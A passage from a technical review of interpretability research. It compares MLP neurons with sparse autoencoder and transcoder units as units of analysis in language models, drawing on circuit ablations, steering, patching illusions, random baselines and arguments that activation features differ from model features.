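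SAE units still did slightly better than neurons. The remaining gap disappeared with a different ranking method, *RelP* (relevance patching), which needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten. RelP calculates gradients in a simplified copy of the model that is accurate only for the current input. For example, it treats the sigmoid in Swish, the attention weights and the normalisation divisors as constants. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the two sentences, times the gradient in the simplified model.

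Gated neurons need a further correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these multiplications. The simplified model is used only to rank the neurons, and all the ablation results come from the original model.

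With RelP, a circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as a circuit of the same number of SAE units. The result held when the researchers ranked neurons without pairs of sentences, and when they used zero ablation. Results for two Gemma 2 models were broadly similar.

This is strong evidence that neurons can be useful units of analysis. It doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons is a feature, because a good circuit only has to work as a whole. The test sentences are also short and follow fixed templates, and grammatical number may be an unusually easy case.

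### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The researchers used RelP to pick out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, then selected 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier research had used a kind of transcoder to find the same six categories in another model.

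They then *steered* each group, meaning they multiplied its activations by a constant. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all but "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons carry the intermediate step.

Scaling the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group by factors between 0 and 2 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases across a set of 50 such questions. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so the diagram of six groups is simpler than the circuit itself. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and nobody has explained what they do. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret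 easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account so far of what a group of neurons computes. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

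To find the mechanism, they used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for a small subspace of the residual stream that carries a given quantity. It tests a candidate subspace by replacing one prompt's values there with another prompt's and checking whether the answer changes as expected. They found that the MLP at layer 18 combines the two inputs. Of its 14,336 neurons, 28 had outgoing weights that pointed substantially into the subspace for the sum. Zero-ablating those 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

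The neurons fall into groups that track the sum's position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 18 + 4 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or 10. Together, these remainders narrow down the answer. Only two neurons track the cycle of 2. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Ablating only these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

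In the longer cycles, it takes several neurons together to give the remainder. Each neuron adds a vector in a two-dimensional plane, and the sum of these vectors points to the right remainder. Later layers use the angle of this sum. Feucht and colleagues found computational structure in the neurons, but it fits features spread over a few neurons better than one neuron per feature.

The same neurons also appear as units in transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that ablating the matching units lowers accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Research on other arithmetic circuits found less order. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises earlier work that described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which one neuron may take part in several heuristics. Feucht and colleagues studied one model in detail and don't assume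 that others work the same way.

### Neurons that can replace each other

If ablating a neuron has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the neuron is unimportant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million prompts, without starting from a list of tasks. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an".

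They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's predicted probabilities don't change and grows the more they change. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are influential for a large share of all prompts, and removing almost all of the other 86,000 neurons in those layers gave 0.053.

They then tried every subset of the six on 100 prompts, with the rest of those layers still ablated. Keeping only the strongest neuron reduced the average divergence to 0.68, from 4.56 when all six were missing. But removing any one of the six, even the strongest, changed almost nothing, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed the whole group. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to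 7.37.

A network can also compensate for an ablation through components that are normally inactive, as in earlier research cited by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Such a backup component would seem irrelevant until something else failed, unlike the six neurons for "an", which are all active in normal operation.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups of neurons, but these groups explain only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new prompts, some group of at most 128 neurons was necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The true share could be considerably higher, because the researchers changed activations only at the last token and may have missed many groups.

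### Values the network never normally sees

Interventions can also make a neuron or direction look more important than it is. Multiplying activations by −4 or forcing door units to high values can put a layer into a state that no real input produces. Mean ablation has a similar problem, because each neuron gets a reasonable value but, in practice, hundreds of thousands of neurons are never all at their averages at once. The network's response to such a state may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

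Makelov and colleagues found a more subtle case that affects directions. They studied *patching*, which replaces a value from one input with the value from another. Their smallest example has one input $x$, three hidden neurons and no nonlinearity:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output equals $x$, and only the third neuron contributes to it. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero.

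The inputs 1 and 5 have hidden vectors (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, the first vector has the value 0.71 and the second has 3.54. Patching 0.71 to 3.54 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch produces this output by using the difference in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second neuron, which never varies without the patch. This makes the direction look as if it carried the input.

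MLP layers have plenty of room for this. In the smallest GPT-2, the output matrix reduces 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect at all. Makelov and colleagues tested sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find directions that seemed to encode the order of the names, then measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name:

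| What they patched | Direction in an MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole layer or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every test. The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect when the part that can't influence the output is removed. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model give the right answer. The search also found a direction with a stronger effect after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

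Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the toy network's third neuron, which determines its output. Removing the part of the neuron's direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Their calculation patches along this vector without rescaling it to length 1, as patching requires, and gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct direction. With rescaling, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so this version of the test can't distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one in such a small network.

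Wu and colleagues make two other points that are stronger. First, a direction that the network uses can still have a part that later layers ignore. Second, the patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed the second point by noting that several components contribute to this task, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. They also concede that in the toy network, which is linear, rotating the hidden layer would turn the misleading direction into the correct one. None of this affects the result for the whole MLP layer in GPT-2, which is fairly convincing evidence that the layer doesn't normally carry the order of the names.

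Patching single neurons is less vulnerable to this problem, because a patch has an effect only if the same neuron both varies and affects the output. In the toy network, patching the third neuron changes the output, but patching the first or second does not. Some risk remains, since two neurons might normally cancel each other out, and patching one of them would then produce an effect that never occurs otherwise. Feucht and colleagues' result for addition is relatively safe because they used the search only in the residual stream and then ablated the neurons directly.

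### From an effect to a meaning

If ablating a neuron changes the output, and the replacement value is a reasonable one, then the network was using the neuron's activation on those inputs. This doesn't show what the neuron represents. For example, in Arora and colleagues' circuit for verb agreement, the automatic description of one neuron's negative activations was "direct references to objects or concepts". When the researchers looked at the examples themselves, they found plural subjects in English, a difference that the ablation results could not have revealed because they are the same under either description.

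The neuron with the highest score in that circuit responds positively to the English word "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. The test used only English sentences, so it can't measure what the neuron contributes when the model reads Russian. A neuron can therefore pass an ablation test for one feature while also representing others.

Interventions are more informative about meaning when they produce a specific change that a label predicts. It is easy to damage a model's arithmetic, but if ablating two supposed parity neurons produces answers with the wrong parity, that is hard to explain unless the label is roughly right. Testing many kinds of input also helps. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million new prompts for cases where the full group of neurons behind "an" was necessary and sufficient, and 99.7% of the 20,339 they found ended in "an". That is good evidence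 about what the group does when it determines a prediction. But its neurons could still make smaller contributions to other predictions, which a test of necessity and sufficiency wouldn't detect.

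## Neurons compared with learned dictionaries

Many researchers assumed that most neurons in language models contribute to several unrelated predictions, and from about 2023 they increasingly replaced neurons with the units of SAEs and transcoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that few of them checked systematically whether the new units were better than neurons. In more recent comparisons, neurons have done better than most people expected.

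### How the dictionaries work

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vector $x$ that it reconstructs:

$$s_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i s_i d_i$$

Unit $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active the unit is, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The $b_i$ and $c$ are biases. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

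$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i s_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that most units are zero for any input. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could halve every activation and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Some dictionaries keep units at zero in other ways. A *TopK* dictionary sets all but the $k$ most active units to zero, and a *JumpReLU* dictionary keeps a unit at zero until its pre-activation passes a learned threshold.

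An SAE describes what a vector contains but not how an MLP layer computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an SAE unit that detects Polish surnames and helps activate another SAE unit after the next MLP layer. An SAE direction typically mixes very many neurons, so the link between the two units passes through many nonlinearities and can change with every input. Testing one prompt therefore doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later unit.

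A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but $x$ is now the MLP layer's input and the target is the layer's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the last term is proportional to the sum of the units' activations. If transcoders replace the MLP layers, unit $i$ in one layer directly adds $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to the pre-activation of unit $j$ in a later layer. With an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.4, it adds 1.2. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it describes the connection for every input. The same trick works for single words. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one unit's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary, and the highest scores went to fragments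 such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski". They had identified a surname detector without running the model on any text.

Neurons already have this advantage, because their incoming and outgoing weights are also fixed, although a gated neuron has two incoming vectors, which complicates the formula. The main reason to prefer transcoder units was that they seemed easier to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 transcoder units and 50 SAE units from the same layer of a small model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the SAE units interpretable. They didn't include neurons in this test.

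### The evidence against neurons

Templeton and colleagues compared their units with neurons. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to errors in code. It became active at the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, and at a division by zero, but not at "rihgt" in English prose. When the researchers set the unit to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that correct code would have produced, despite the bug.

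In a random sample of units from the smallest SAE, 82% had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the preceding layers. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then described 100 random units and 100 random neurons and used the descriptions to predict their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the SAE units. Claude 3 Opus also rated how well the text that activated each unit or neuron fitted its description, and by this measure the SAE units were more specific.

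This is reasonable evidence that the SAE units were easier to describe. The correlations are weaker evidence about whether neurons are the features of their own layers, because a concept in the residual stream could come from many neurons in different layers, each only weakly correlated with the total. The results may also depend on careful selection of examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced the basic findings with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and that units for similar topics were hard to tell apart.

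### Neurons on a benchmark for dictionaries

Ye and colleagues treated each neuron as a dictionary unit, with its activation as the coefficient and its outgoing weights as the direction. They ran SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, on several models. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token. The table shows some results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Higher is better except in the third row.

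| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Neurons with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Detecting a concept with a simple classifier | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Splitting one concept over several units | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Separating concepts that occur together | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
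| Share of the layer's output variance reproduced | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Removing the weaker activations nearly closes the gap in the first row, so much of the SAE's advantage there may come from sparsity rather than from better directions. The last column makes the scores harder to interpret, because neurons with random weights are only 0.03 behind trained neurons in the first row and beat the ten most active neurons in the second. Those ten neurons also reproduce only 16% of the output's variance. SAEs lead most clearly in separating concepts that occur together, although Ye and colleagues found those scores highly unstable.

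One of them also rated 50 units of each kind without knowing the source. The rater found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons from the ten-most-active version, 15 of the SAE units and 27 of the transcoder units. The transcoder's lead came mostly from simple patterns such as particular words or punctuation marks. For higher-level concepts the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order. Dunefsky and colleagues had called 38 of their 50 SAE units interpretable, so raters clearly have very different standards, and only the comparisons within each study mean much.

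Ye and colleagues found that the neurons and transcoder units were mostly different units, so overlap between them would explain little of any similarity in their scores. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a transcoder unit that wrote in nearly the same direction, and these matching units made up 3.2% of the transcoder's total. The researchers couldn't tell whether the other transcoder units were simpler parts of what the neurons do or artifacts of the transcoder.

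### Transcoder units that copy neurons

These small percentages understate the overlap. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the units that copy neurons are, on average, active more than ten times as often as the others.

They began by treating each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. If a neuron's gate projection $g$ is large and positive, the nonlinearity leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is roughly $g$ times the other projection $u$. This product can be rewritten as

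$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}(g+u)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(g-u)^2$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is 9 and comes entirely from the first term, but if $u$ is −3, it is −9 and comes entirely from the second. Positive and negative activations therefore have different incoming directions. For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the 32, 64 or 128 activations largest in absolute value and set the others to zero. A single cutoff for all layers wouldn't work, because in some models activations grow about tenfold from early to late layers.

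A transcoder unit is called a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions to one neuron's incoming and outgoing vectors, respectively. Both pairs must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Two random vectors in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so chance can't explain the matches.

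How common neuron features are depends on the cutoff for encoder similarity. At 0.6, they account for 38 to 83% of unit activity in the layer two-thirds of the way through each model. At 0.7, they account for 14 to 59% across 13 public transcoders, averaged over the second half of each model, and for more than half in seven of them. The stricter cutoff is probably better. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, when a neuron and its matching unit had a similarity above 0.7, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly when the unit was active. Between 0.5 and 0.7 the prediction was poor, though the sample had only 15 such pairs.

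Wider transcoders learn decoder vectors that match more of a layer's neurons. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with a match rose from 78% for a transcoder with about 32,000 units to 93% for one with about 256,000, and then stopped rising. Training could have produced decoder vectors in any direction, so these matches are good evidence that neurons are natural units for reproducing what the layer does.

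A transcoder whose units match a layer's neurons is weak evidence that each neuron has one meaning. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a transcoder can copy it with one unit, or use two units with the same decoder vector, one for cats and one for cars. If no input contains both, the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty are the same either way, so the training loss doesn't directly favor splitting the neuron.

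It is not very informative either when a neuron has no close match in a learned dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP layer to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new layer had the same design and the same number of neurons, so it could have reproduced the original exactly, but only 72.6% of the original neurons had a close match in it.

### Different seeds and matching slopes

If a dictionary finds something real in the model, a second dictionary trained from different random starting weights should find it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their starting weights. With about 256,000 units in each transcoder, roughly 20,400 units in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Nearly 90% of neuron features had a match, compared with about 3% of the other units.

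The study's conclusion that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP layer doesn't fit well with its results for JumpReLU transcoders. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, about 67,000 units recurred but only 13,000 units were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring units matched no single neuron. Nobody has explained what these units are, and most of the public transcoders in the study use JumpReLU. The TopK units may be unstable partly because they weren't trained enough. Their encoder vectors stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, whereas those of neuron features moved far away. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active units had also moved far from their starting values.

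Another test compares how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a matrix of slopes, each giving the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. A transcoder can have accurate outputs and wrong slopes. For example, if a layer outputs $2x$ and its inputs are always close to 1 or 3, a replacement that outputs a constant 2 near 1 and a constant 6 near 3 will have small errors. But its slope is 0 instead of 2, so it would wrongly predict that an intervention making a small change to the input has no effect.

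Each active transcoder unit contributes the matrix $d_i e_i^{\top}$ to the transcoder's Jacobian, so researchers can measure the contribution of any group of units. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, while the other units together reached only about 0.05. The most active neurons generally did better than the transcoder in late layers.

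The test may favour neuron features, since the layer's own Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. But a unit that correctly combined several neurons should also improve the match, and the other units barely improve it. The more serious limitation is that the Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger ones in this way.

They also tried replacing MLP layers with their most active neurons, which worked badly at first. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than with transcoders, although transcoders still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the map's training directly rewarded matching predictions, whereas the standard transcoder objective rewards only accurate outputs and sparsity.

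### Where dictionaries still do better

Single transcoder units are much better than single neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases, including "social security" and "public health", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other, so detecting a single word wasn't enough. In the first layer, the best neuron for each phrase scored 0.89 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eight neurons together scored 0.99, and a single transcoder unit scored nearly as high.

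These scores make single neurons look better than they are. The text that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder units and 0.0% of the neurons. A neuron can therefore help distinguish "social security" from similar phrases while responding most strongly to something else. The dictionary's advantage over neurons depends on how researchers train it. For Qwen 3 4B, one kind of transcoder matched 21.7% of the phrases, an ordinary TopK transcoder 2.6% and neurons 0.6%.

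In every model tested, single neurons did better on average than single transcoder units across 113 other classification tasks. Given the results with phrases, a neuron's success on such a task doesn't show that it represents the concept.

The evidence from early layers also favours dictionaries over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built circuits from transcoder units for up to 200 prompts per model. Neuron features made up at most 33% of the units in the first third of the layers and, for nearly every transcoder, about 40% or more in the last third. When they kept only the most influential units, the share usually fell further in early layers but often stayed about the same in late ones. One possible reason is that early layers compute more in superposition.

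Dictionaries also do better than neurons when a test includes weaker activations. In a *sorting test*, a language model is given ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must match a new excerpt to the right unit. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when all the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from across the whole range. Keeping only the largest activations therefore makes neurons look cleaner partly because it leaves out the inputs on which they are polysemantic.

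### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average and spread. They then trained SAEs on the residual stream and asked a language model to describe the SAEs' units. To score a description, they highlighted words in a text and asked the language model whether these were the words that activated the unit.

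The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were further apart in the smallest models. Scores dropped almost to chance when each occurrence of a word received new random numbers as its input. This suggests that random networks otherwise score above chance because they turn the same word into similar vectors each time. An SAE can then find units that detect single words, and those units are easy to describe.

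Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. A unit that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones, so a unit like the one for code errors is unlikely to appear in a random network. But researchers can't distinguish such a unit from a simple word detector using the description scores they often use to argue that dictionaries are better than neurons.

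Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. This baseline nearly matched fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Trained SAE | Decoder kept near random values |
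|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These decoder vectors are not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees. That is enough for a vector to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point. The encoder was also trained. SAEs with completely fixed decoder vectors explained only 58% of the variance of the activations, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and were clearly worse at editing facts. The results show that the standard tests are too easy, but they don't show that training an SAE achieves nothing.

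Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time, and gave each SAE as many units as there were directions. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all for the most common features, while the TopK design recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions, even when the data fit its assumptions exactly. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and they didn't test transcoders.

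### A language model with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model whose MLP neurons could serve as ground truth. The five-layer model was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active keep their values for each token. A language model could predict these neurons' activity from written descriptions with 87% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The accuracy was 61% for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well and 67% for an ordinary transformer with as many neurons as the sparse model, so the improvement came mostly from sparsity rather than width.

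The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on one of the sparse MLP layers. Like the layer, each had 8,192 units, of which eight could be active at a time. On average, the closest transcoder unit had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a neuron's outgoing vector, compared with 0.47 for the closest SAE unit. The transcoder also did better than the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active units or the type of dictionary.

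The SAE's failure is surprising because every output of this layer is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder has more information, since it must reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs. But the experiment can't show whether neurons are features in an ordinary language model, because the researchers designed this layer so that its neurons are its features.

### When polysemantic neurons are the wrong unit

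The same model offers a clear case where neurons are the wrong unit for listing concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. By their measure, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what each ordinary neuron responded to. One ordinary neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one that promoted words for body parts after "own" and another that promoted time expressions after "upon". Each ordinary neuron's weights were roughly a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it combined.

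Here the conclusion is safe because the researchers know what the original units were. Nobody knows the original units of an ordinary language model, so finding neurons that look polysemantic doesn't show that some other set of units is right. Researchers also need a dictionary that outperforms neurons on a test that random baselines fail, and most of the published advantages of dictionaries come from tests that such baselines nearly pass. The case against neurons is strongest for early layers and specific phrases, and weakest for strong activations in late layers, where transcoders often copy neurons.

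A polysemantic neuron can still be a unit of the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". The prompt activated three neurons in one late layer. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". None is specific to "red", but the first two together pushed the model towards the right answer.

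One of the researchers' own transcoders had units whose strongest examples all contained the word "red". The decoder vector of one such unit had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' outgoing vectors, mainly the first two. This unit matches the concept better than any single neuron does and makes the circuit easier to read. But in a public transcoder for the same layer, the only relevant units in the circuit were neuron features related to the three neurons, so whether "red" had its own unit depended on which transcoder the researchers used.

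## Arguments that activations and features are different things

Comparing neurons with dictionary units takes for granted that a layer's activations contain its features in some form. In January 2025 Chughtai and Bushnaq, two researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, questioned this. They distinguished *features of the activations*, which help to describe the statistical patterns in a layer's activations, from *features of the model*, which are the variables that the network's own computation uses. Features of the model are features in the computational sense. The argument that the two can differ runs roughly as follows:

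1. A layer's activations depend on the data and on the weights up to that layer.
2. The variables that the network uses also depend on the weights after that layer.
3. Methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation ignore those later weights.

Such methods can therefore find patterns that the network doesn't use and miss variables that it does use. Chughtai and Bushnaq include SAEs, principal components and the inspection of single neurons among these methods. The premises are hard to deny, so the dispute is about how often the two kinds of feature differ in trained networks. Chughtai and Bushnaq support their claim with four hypothetical cases.

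### Patterns in the data and ways of dividing them up

Activations can contain a pattern that the network does not use. Suppose a network receives two numbers and outputs their sum, and every pair in its data happens to lie on a circle. A plot of the activations would show the circle, but the network only adds, and it would add pairs off the circle in the same way. A researcher who saw the plot might wrongly conclude that the network represents an angle.

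A simple intervention would not expose the mistake in this example, although some commenters replied that interventions would expose such mistakes. Moving the activations along the circle from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) changes the output from 1 to 1.4, exactly as one would predict from the angle. Only moving them off the circle shows that the angle plays no special role. Chughtai and Bushnaq similarly replied that it is hard to tell by intervening whether a direction is a true feature of the model or merely lies close to one.

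If the network does use a curve, later layers might read it through 100 directions, most of them covering the few segments that matter for the task. An SAE with 500 units would place its directions wherever they best reconstruct the activations, so most of the 500 would match none of the 100.

The third case has four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately. If the colour and shape directions all have length 1, and each colour direction is at right angles to each shape direction, an SAE with four units can reconstruct every object in two ways. It can add a colour unit to a shape unit, for a total activity of 2, or it can give each object its own unit, with an activity of about 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours one unit per object, so training produces units for combinations of colour and shape, which the later layers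 don't use.

Chughtai and Bushnaq don't think that SAEs always learn composite features instead of separate ones. If three items from each of two lists are present at once, an SAE needs nine active units to represent every pair but only six to represent the items separately, so sparsity favours the separate features. But the sparser description needn't be the one the network uses.

These cases count more against learned dictionaries than against neurons, because a neuron's axis comes from the architecture, not from a fit to the activations. In the colour and shape case, all four combinations occur, and under that condition the energy theorems for linear neurons favour separate neurons. But the case of the ignored pattern does cast doubt on the claim that a neuron's feature was *learned*, as do the random transformers whose dictionary units were easy to describe.

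### A square that no neuron represents

The fourth case applies directly to neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate $x^2$. Four neurons are enough to get the square right at every whole number from −2 to 2:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x-1)$$

| $x$ | $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(-x-1)$ | Output |
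|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In the earlier construction for $x^2$, no single neuron represents the square. The network represents it only along the readout direction (1, 1, 2, 2), and nothing in the activations shows that this direction is important. If the five inputs are equally common, the first principal component explains about 73% of the variance. This component separates positive inputs from negative ones, but it is orthogonal to the readout direction, so changes along it don't affect the output.

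Changing only the readout changes what the network computes. With weights (1, −1, 0, 0) the same four neurons output $x$, and with weights (1, 1, 0, 0) they output $|x|$. All three networks have identical hidden activations, so it is impossible to determine from those activations alone which quantity a given network computes.

This refutes the strong form of the premise for this layer, but not the weaker form, because the square is still a direction and, like the tent map, could become a single neuron's activation in the next layer.

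Chughtai and Bushnaq anticipated the objection that anyone can read the direction off the output weights. In their larger example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, and the layer writes its results into a residual stream of 10,000 coordinates. The groups of neurons must overlap, and the output matrix no longer isolates one direction per function. A dictionary trained on the activations might contain many by-products of the calculations, and these could look fairly interpretable because each relates to a real subtask. Nobody has shown that language models work like this, though, and the clearest trained examples of many functions sharing neurons are still very small networks.

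### How much the four cases prove

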